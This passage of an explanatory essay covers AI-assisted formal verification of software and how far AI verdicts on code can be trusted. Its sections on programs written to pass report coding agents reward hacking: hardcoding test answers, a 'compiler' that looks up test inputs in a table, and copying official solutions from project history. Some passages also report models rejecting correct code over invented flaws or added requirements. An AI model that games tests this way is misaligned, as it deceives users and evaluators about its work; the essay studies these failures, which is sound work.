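Medley and Manolios connected two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, to the theorem prover ACL2s. The model proposes a ranking function, and ACL2s checks that it is a valid expression, then tries to prove that its value decreases. If the proof fails, ACL2s looks for values that show the proposal is wrong, and the model receives these as feedback. Many of the models' errors were simpler, such as unbalanced brackets.

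Feedback on the latest failure helped, but adding a history of earlier failures often made the results worse, and the best configuration for both models left it out. On hard problems, gpt-oss-120b sometimes repeated nearly the same idea until it ran out of space, for example trying the constants 3121, 3122 and 3123 in turn.

The models also had trouble with combinations of loops, even when they could prove that each loop terminated on its own. ACL2s can often separate the loops. One function, for example, continues in two cases. If `x` is positive and less than `y`, it triples `x` and doubles `y`. If `x` is greater than `y`, it adds 1 to `y`. ACL2s can prove that the second case never leads to the first, and that the second case terminates, without the model's help. The model only has to show that repeatedly tripling `x` and doubling `y` eventually makes `x` at least as large as `y`.

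With this division of labour, the system solved 39% more problems than the better model alone and more than three times as many as ACL2s's built-in analysis. Many of the problems were newly generated functions, whose answers the models could not have memorised.

A drawback of requiring certificates is that a system has to treat a correct verdict as unknown when the model cannot prove it. The rejected witnesses for non-termination showed that this happens often.

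### Full proofs

Invariants and ranking functions suit particular kinds of claim. In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or ACL2, one can state and prove almost any mathematical claim about a program. This is a proof in Lean that a function returns the larger of two integers:

```
def larger (a b : Int) : Int := if a > b then a else b

theorem larger_correct (a b : Int) :
    a ≤ larger a b ∧ b ≤ larger a b ∧
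    (larger a b = a ∨ larger a b = b) := by
  unfold larger; split <;> omega
```

The theorem states the specification that the result is at least as large as both numbers and equal to one of them. The last line tells Lean how to find a proof: insert the definition, consider the cases `a > b` and `a ≤ b` separately, and use a procedure for integer arithmetic in each. These instructions produce a detailed proof, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step. If we changed `>` to `<` in the function, the arithmetic procedure would fail and Lean would reject the theorem.

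A model can write anything in the last line without risking soundness, as long as it can't change the theorem or add assumptions. Checking a finished proof is also more predictable than checking an invariant with a solver, because the kernel doesn't have to search.

The programming language Dafny combines the two approaches. A programmer or a model writes the specification, invariants and ranking functions next to the code, and a solver tries to prove the remaining conditions.

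### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal verification company. The libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each test is a small program that passes arbitrary bytes to a library, and a crash means there is a bug.

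Anthropic turned these fuzz tests, which try many inputs, into specifications. Claude had to prove that each test program exits normally for every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Rocq's kernel checked all the proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project covered 239 test programs and took a few weeks.

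There are more than 10^150,000,000 possible inputs under 64 MB, so there isn't enough time to test them all. A proof can cover all of them with one argument. Undecidability is not an obstacle here, because the programs also have a fixed memory budget.

The proofs are about compiled RISC-V code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. Smith (2026) gives their total length in the title, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. No person could review this much text, but nobody has to, because the kernel checks it.

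While attempting the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the earlier tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Claude patched some of the libraries before it could prove them safe, so those proofs apply only to the patched versions. Anthropic also published specifications that Claude had been unable to prove.

Anthropic compares the new project with the verification of the operating system kernel seL4, which took 20 person-years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives about 3 person-years for the compiler CompCert. The new project shows that AI can greatly reduce the human labour, but it proved much weaker properties. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas most of the new proofs would still hold if a library returned wrong answers without crashing. Claude came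 closer to the seL4 result in one case, proving that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard for the format.

The proofs cover only what the test programs do with a library, in a single-threaded model of Linux and RISC-V. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with different supporting code, and the proofs don't apply directly to those setups.

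### Other large proofs

Proofs for x86 processors are harder because their instructions are more complicated. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof in Lean that covers every run of one x86 program, from the moment Linux starts it. Before the program's own code begins, glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, compares some strings. Its comparison function has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the counterpart in the smaller C library that Anthropic used on RISC-V has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. The proof shows that every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way, but it does not rule out a crash before that point.

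In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to verify the compiled ARM code of libsignal, the software that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Besides the absence of crashes, the agents proved properties such as forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean.

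People still have to trust about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and the properties to prove. A proof kernel also can't check whether a specification matches what its writers meant. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) emphasise this second limit in *The proof is in the spec*.

It takes less work to prove properties of a copy of the program. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents translate functions from CPython, the standard Python interpreter, from C into Lean. The agents tested each copy against the real function on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. A second agent has accepted 4,071 functions so far, about 16% of CPython. Lean's kernel guarantees the theorems about the copies, but only the tests and the second agent's review connect the copies to the C code. The project still produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that let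 ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

### What stays impossible

For every sound checker, some safe programs have no certificate that the checker accepts. Otherwise, an algorithm could list all the safe programs by trying every text as a certificate for every program, and no algorithm can list them all.

Every safe program has an invariant, because "this is a state that the program can reach" meets all three conditions. We can write this invariant as a formula about whole numbers, using addition, multiplication, "for every" and "there is", but no algorithm can check the three conditions for every such formula. If we restrict the formulas to a kind that an algorithm can always check, such as linear inequalities, then some safe programs have no suitable invariant of that kind.

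Ranking functions are similar. If a loop terminates from every starting state, the number of iterations left is a ranking function, but proving that this number is finite for every state is the original problem of proving termination.

Non-termination has no general finite witness either. A repeated state can prove that a program runs forever, but some endless programs never repeat one:

```
n = 0
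while n >= 0: n = n + 1
```

Here "`n` is at least 0" is enough, because it is true at the start, stays true after each iteration, and guarantees that the loop continues. But no algorithm can confirm non-halting for every program that runs forever, so no single type of checkable evidence can cover all of them.

Proof search also has no computable time limit. Suppose an algorithm `has_certificate` could always determine whether a program has a certificate of safety. We could then write this program, where Q is its own text and `fail()` leads to a bad state:

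```
def q():
    if has_certificate(Q): fail()
```

If the algorithm answers yes, `q` fails, so it is unsafe and a sound checker accepts no certificate for it. If the algorithm answers no, `q` stops safely. The record of that run proves that `q` is safe, and any reasonable checker accepts it as a certificate. Either answer is wrong, so no such algorithm exists.

It follows that no computable function of a program's length bounds the length of its shortest certificate. If one did, `has_certificate` could try every text up to that length. A better model may find certificates sooner, but a failed search, however long, doesn't in general show that no certificate exists.

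### Writing the program and its proof together

Rice's theorem concerns an algorithm that has to judge whatever program it receives. A model that writes a new program has an easier task, because it can choose one it can prove correct. The proof of Rice's theorem puts an arbitrary computation `M(x)` before the useful code, but a function that squares numbers doesn't need to include such a computation.

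For safety, this freedom is enough to avoid the theorem completely. Proving the Goldbach program safe would prove the conjecture. But if we replace its forbidden operation with an ordinary `return`, the program is obviously safe. If the conjecture is true, the old and new programs behave identically, because neither ever reaches that line.

The same method works for any program in which a simple test can detect bad states just before they occur. For example, a model can add a line that stops the program with an error message before it reads past the end of an array. This line turns a dangerous error in an unsafe program into a controlled stop, and its only effect on a safe program is to take a little time. Every safe program of this kind therefore behaves the same as a program that is easy to prove safe, even though no algorithm can decide which of the original programs were safe.

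If the checker rejects the proof, the model can also change the code. It might split a long function in two, replace a clever loop with a plain one, or keep an extra variable that makes the invariant simpler. A verifier for existing software generally has to work with the code as written.

AI systems have already written substantial programs with machine-checkable proofs. *log who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, an implementation of zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved in Lean. OpenNET reports that in an Anthropic project, Claude used Rust to write an interpreter for part of the Python language, along with a proof for the Rust verifier Verus that the interpreter follows a formal description of how CPython behaves.

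Andrews and Zhang point out that Python has no precise written definition, so a description of the language has to be compared with the real interpreter. Anthropic ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the real interpreter and one that follows the description, and the results agreed 99.95% of the time. At most about 900 programs gave different results, all because of known edge cases.

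Termination is harder to build in than safety. A model can give every loop a maximum number of rounds, but if the maximum is too low, the program returns the wrong result. Lean, Rocq and ACL2 require a proof of termination before they accept an ordinary function as part of their logic, and this excludes some functions completely. Suppose we list every program that takes and returns whole numbers and that a given sound system can prove to stop on every input. We then define a function that, for input n, runs the n-th program on n and adds 1 to the result. This function always stops, but it differs from the n-th program on input n, so it differs from every program on the list. No program that computes it therefore has a termination proof in that system.

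Some specifications also leave a model no program that is easy to prove correct. Suppose the task is to write a program that prints "true" if Goldbach's conjecture is true and "false" otherwise. Either a one-line program that prints "true" or one that prints "false" is correct, and both obviously stop, but the model would have to settle the conjecture to prove which one is correct.

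## How far can an AI's verdict that code is correct be relied on?

An AI's approval of a program is evidence that the program is correct. The strength of that evidence depends on the AI's error rates, how many of the programs it judges are faulty, and whether someone has searched for a program it will accept. A checked proof removes most of this uncertainty, but only about whether the program meets its written specification.

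### What an approval is worth

Suppose that 10% of the changes to a codebase are faulty. A reviewer catches 90% of the faulty changes and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. For 1,000 changes, this gives:

| | Approved | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Good | 855 | 45 | 900 |

Of the 865 approved changes, 10 are faulty, or about 1.2%. If a release contains 100 approved changes and their faults are independent, the chance that all 100 are good is (855/865)¹⁰⁰, or about 31%, so the chance that at least one is faulty is about 69%. That chance is lower if faults cluster, for example because several changes share one misunderstanding, but the expected number of faulty changes per release is still about 1.2.

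In general, let b be the share of changes that are faulty, m the share of faulty changes that the reviewer misses, and a the share of good changes that it flags. The share of approved changes that are faulty is

bm / (bm + (1 − b)(1 − a)).

With the same reviewer, the share of approved changes that are faulty is about 0.1% if 1% of all changes are faulty, and 9.5% if half of them are. To judge how far to trust an approval, a team therefore needs an estimate of how often its code is faulty before review, as well as the reviewer's miss rate.

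### Choosing among mostly wrong programs

The base rate of correct programs can be much lower when a model generates many programs and a verifier picks one. Suppose 10% of the generated programs are correct, and the verifier passes 95% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 programs, it passes 95 correct ones and 45 wrong ones, so about 32% of the programs it passes are wrong. This verifier misses fewer faults than the reviewer above, but 90% of the programs it checks are wrong.

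If the model keeps writing programs for a task until one passes, that program has the same 32% chance of being wrong whether it was the first attempt or the thousandth. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that this limits accuracy no matter how much computing power is available.

More attempts can even increase the share of accepted programs that are wrong, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model writes a correct program 90% of the time for easy tasks and 1% of the time for hard ones, with equal numbers of each. With one attempt per task, the programs that the verifier above accepts are mostly for easy tasks, and about 6% of them are wrong. With unlimited attempts, it eventually accepts a program for every task. Then 84% of the accepted programs for hard tasks are wrong, as are 42% of all accepted programs.

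Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect on HumanEval. They used the benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to check which accepted programs were correct. One faulty program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but converted fractions to whole numbers. It passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

Accepted programs were wrong more often when they came from weaker models, and some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models in that comparison. The models are now old, but the limit on what more attempts can achieve follows from simple arithmetic and applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong programs.

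Larger test suites also miss errors. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's hidden tests and submitted them to the programming site LeetCode. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. Tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI notes that the tests in a real project's code change can be too strict because developers wrote them for one particular solution.

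### Programs written to pass

So far, the verifier's error rate for wrong programs has stayed at 5%. That figure is an average over wrong programs that somebody wrote without knowing the tests. An agent that sees test results and edits its code until the tests pass is searching for programs that the tests accept, whether or not they are correct. An extreme result of such a search is:

```
def square(n):
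    return {2: 4, 3: 9, 10: 100}[n]
```

A function can pass tests for 2, 3 and 10 and crash on every other number. If an agent gets 10% of its programs right and edits the rest until they pass their tests without becoming correct, 90% of the accepted programs are wrong.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested how far visible tests overstate the quality of agents' code. It gave agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a reader for a data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, and a hidden test would do both in one query.

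Nearly all the agents' programs passed nearly all the visible tests, but many failed hidden ones. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the average difference between the two pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points. The 90th percentile of the difference rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. More rounds of editing did not reliably reduce the difference. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table.

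Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference reward hacking, which means exploiting the measure of success without doing the task. Some of it is probably ordinary bugs, since an honest attempt can handle each feature on its own and still fail when the features interact. In either case, the visible tests are equally misleading to someone deciding whether to rely on the program.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 3,810 runs that had passed a benchmark's tests, looking for deliberate exploitation. A run counted as a violation only if its record showed a specific trick, evidence that the agent had chosen it knowingly, and a connection between the trick and the score. Language models judged the runs, and they agreed with two human reviewers on all 31 sampled runs where the humans agreed with each other.

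These are the results for SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to real software:

| Model | Tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

Each percentage covers only tasks that the model passed, and a task counts if any passing run on it contained a violation. The newest models' percentages cover fewer tasks, with 36 for Fable 5.1 compared with 49 for Fable 5. This explains little of the drop, since Fable 5's rate on those 36 tasks was still 67%. The table shows that newer models can cheat much more or much less than their predecessors, so an old estimate of how far to trust passing tests may no longer hold. It doesn't show that one model is inherently more honest than another, because the models ran under different conditions.

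The most common trick was to find the official solution in the project's recorded history. A copied official solution is probably correct, so this cheating mainly exaggerates the model's ability. On a new task with no solution to copy, the model may write much worse code than its score suggests. Closing one route to the solution did not always work, because agents could reach it another way.

### How often models misjudge code

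When a model judges code without running it, false alarms can be far more common than missed defects. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a task description and a program, and asked whether the program met the description. Each task had a correct program and a faulty one. The first two percentage columns give Claude Sonnet 4.5's results when it had to answer only yes or no. The last two apply these rates to a codebase in which 10% of programs are faulty.

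| Benchmark | Faulty programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Faulty share of approvals | False share of warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 2.4% | 26.2% | 0.4% | 71% |
| MBPP | 6.6% | 58.5% | 1.7% | 85% |
| QuixBugs | 5.0% | 40.0% | 0.9% | 79% |

Under these assumptions, the model's approvals would be fairly reliable, but most of its warnings would be wrong. Asking for more detail made some models stricter but not more accurate. When GPT-4o also had to explain its answer and suggest a fix, it accepted almost no faulty MBPP programs, down from 19, but rejected 451 correct ones, up from 184.

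Nearly half of the explanations given for wrong rejections described a logic error that wasn't there, and another 14% added a requirement that wasn't in the description. Some of the rejections may be reasonable, since a short description can leave the handling of unusual inputs unspecified. The models are also no longer the strongest available, and they couldn't run the code.

Reviewing a change to a large project is harder than judging one function. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) contains 174 past changes to open-source Python projects, each of which introduced a defect that was later fixed. The best review agents, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about 33% of these defects and nearly half of the most serious ones. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found only 8.1%, although the evaluators rated 78% of its comments as useful.

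If a reviewer catches 33% of faulty changes and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, an approval lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to about 7%. The real benefit may be larger, because this benchmark includes only defects that got past whatever checks the projects' developers used and leaves out the easier faults that those checks caught. The 33% is approximate, because language models judged whether a comment had identified the defect, and one of them agreed with the majority of three human experts on only 72% of sampled comments.

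Models can also sort a static analyser's warnings into real faults and false alarms. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), the best method correctly classified 93% to 94% of warnings from industrial software. This can save reviewers a lot of work, but it gives up soundness, because the model may dismiss a warning about a real fault, and the combined system then accepts a faulty program.

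### Which reported flaws are real?

Although a failing input can settle a claim that code is faulty, people disagree about how many of the security flaws that AI reports are real. Anthropic publishes counts for its search of open-source software, which stood as follows on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
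| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The firms judged 94.2% of the candidate flaws they reviewed to be real. Anthropic gave priority to the candidates that seemed most serious, so the rate may differ for the roughly 31,600 that the firms haven't reviewed. Maintainers were sent 3,225 reports without this review. "Acknowledged" means only that a maintainer replied. The 629 fixes are stronger confirmation, but they undercount real flaws because fixes take time and maintainers may leave minor bugs unfixed.

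The security company VulnCheck is much more sceptical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that a newer Anthropic service sent 34 findings to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and had yet to judge the other nine. In an earlier case VulnCheck describes, the maintainers found that three of five reported flaws were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

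The firms' figure of 94.2% and curl's six out of 25 measure different things. The firms judged whether a flaw was real, and included real flaws that maintainers would decline to fix because they fall outside the project's security concerns. Curl's maintainers judged whether a finding was a vulnerability in their project. Curl is a single project, so its results may not be typical. Mozilla, for example, fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in one month with the help of AI, according to Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*.

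These counts don't show how many flaws the models missed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. But a benchmark can contain only flaws that somebody already knows about. A scan that finds nothing makes a flaw less likely, but nobody can directly measure by how much.

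### Does a second reviewer help?

A second reviewer with the same error rates could check the 865 changes approved in the first example. If its errors were independent of the first reviewer's, it would approve about 812 good changes and one faulty one, reducing the share of faulty approvals from 1.2% to 0.12%. If it always made the same mistakes as the first reviewer, the share would remain 1.2%.

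Most real cases are somewhere in between. If two reviewers each miss a fraction m of faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss a fault is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

With m = 10%, this is 1% if ρ is 0, 5.5% if ρ is 0.5, and 10% if ρ is 1. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that correlation is likely to be high when related models write and review code without an external specification, because they share training data and methods.

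Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, tested whether programs, rather than reviewers, make correlated errors. They repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program and made correlated errors. AI agents wrote 48 versions in three programming languages, using models from several companies. When the researchers ran every version on a million random inputs, at least two versions failed on 429 of them, compared with 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which changing the model or language doesn't remove.

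Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 inputs for a single version to 131 for a majority vote among three. More than two thirds of the possible groups of three had no failures. If the versions had failed independently, though, the average group would have failed on fewer than one input in a million. Calculating a vote's failure rate from its members' error rates, on the assumption that they fail independently, can therefore understate it several hundredfold.

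In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code and text, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by the same model also overlapped more than reviews by different models. This suggests that a model reviewing its own work has some of the same blind spots it had when writing it. But GPT-5.4 may have been a better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. Song also could not confirm the origin of some of the same-model data.

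A model can still find many of its own mistakes. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models did security reviews of 89 programs they had written, all of which the solver Z3 had proved vulnerable. They recognised 70 as vulnerable and missed 19, or 21%. The experiment didn't include other reviewers for comparison, so it doesn't show whether self-review is worse. It also gives no false-alarm rate, because none of the programs were safe.

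Self-written tests are most misleading when the model has misunderstood the task. Take again the task of adding up the odd numbers at even positions, where positions start at 0. If a model counts positions from 1, it might write this function and test:

```
def f(lst):
    return sum(x for x in lst[1::2] if x % 2 == 1)

assert f([5, 8, 7, 1]) == 1
```

The test passes, although the right answer is 12. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues more generally that such tests confirm what their author expected, which may not be what the user needs. Fuzzers that look for crashes, static analysers and proof checkers don't depend on the model's expectations in this way, but none of them would find this mistake without a correct specification.

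### What a valid proof leaves open

With a sound proof checker, a model can't get a false theorem accepted, however often it tries. The remaining risk is in what the theorem leaves out and what it assumes. Suppose the specification for a sorting function is "for every list of integers, the result is in ascending order". This program meets it:

```
def sort(xs):
    return []
```

The specification omits the requirement that the result contain the same integers as the input. A search for the easiest program to prove correct would probably find this one early, so optimising against an incomplete specification has the same problem as optimising against incomplete tests. Kleppmann expects the main difficulty in verification to shift from writing proofs to defining the right specification, and suggests that AI could help translate between formal and ordinary language. But if one model writes both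 the program and its specification, a single misunderstanding can affect both.

A specification can also cover every result the code should return and still omit something the user cares about, such as running time. A function that compares a password with the stored one may be proved to return the right answer every time, even though it stops at the first wrong character. An attacker who measures its running time can then work out the password one character at a time.

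Every proof that code is correct relies on an accurate description of the environment and, if it is about source code, on a correct compiler. The program that checks the proof must also be correct, and Rocq's developers keep a public list of past bugs that made it possible to prove false statements. Checking a proof with a second, independently written checker reduces this risk.

Faults of this kind have occurred in practice. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr, 2011) describes tests of compilers on randomly generated programs. CompCert, the compiler with a machine-checked proof, sometimes silently produced wrong machine code because of faults in the part that first processes the source code, which the proof didn't cover at the time. In another case, CompCert produced a PowerPC instruction containing a number too large to fit, because the formal description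 of the processor omitted the limit.

The same tests are good evidence that verification works. All the other compilers had bugs in the stages that transform and optimise programs, but Yang and colleagues found none in CompCert's proved versions of these stages. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in three verified distributed systems (systems that run on several computers at once). Most of the 16 bugs they found were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, and none were in the proved protocols.

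In the cases above, developers still had to fix faults in the unproved parts of their systems. Galois, a verification company, describes proving a system correct as "the last patch you need", which is too strong for a whole system. The description is closer to the truth for a particular kind of bug in a particular piece of code, if the proof's assumptions hold.

### Comparing kinds of verdict

A bounded check, which falls between testing and proof, covers every case up to some limit. For example, there are 341 lists of at most four numbers where each number is 0, 1, 2 or 3. A computer can run a sorting function on all of them in a moment. The result is certain for those lists but guarantees nothing about a list of five numbers.

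A proof is stronger evidence than a test, but it can support a less useful claim. A sorting function proved never to crash could still return the wrong list every time, which a few ordinary tests would quickly reveal. It can therefore make sense to prove that the function never crashes and test whether it sorts correctly.

| Verdict | What it supports | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A model's opinion | A probability, if someone has measured the model's error rates on similar code and knows roughly how much of the code is faulty | Any individual program, especially if its author optimised it for approval |
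| Agreement of several samples | A higher probability, because occasional slips rarely repeat | Misconceptions that the samples share |
| Passed tests | Correct behaviour on the tested inputs, if the expected results are right | Behaviour on all other inputs, especially if the author could see the tests |
| Bounded check | No violation in any case within the limit | Larger inputs and longer runs |
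| Sound analysis | The checked property for every run, under the tool's stated assumptions | Properties it doesn't check, and code that breaks the assumptions |
| Checked proof | The theorem exactly as stated, if the checker is sound | Requirements missing from the theorem, and differences between the formal model and the real system |
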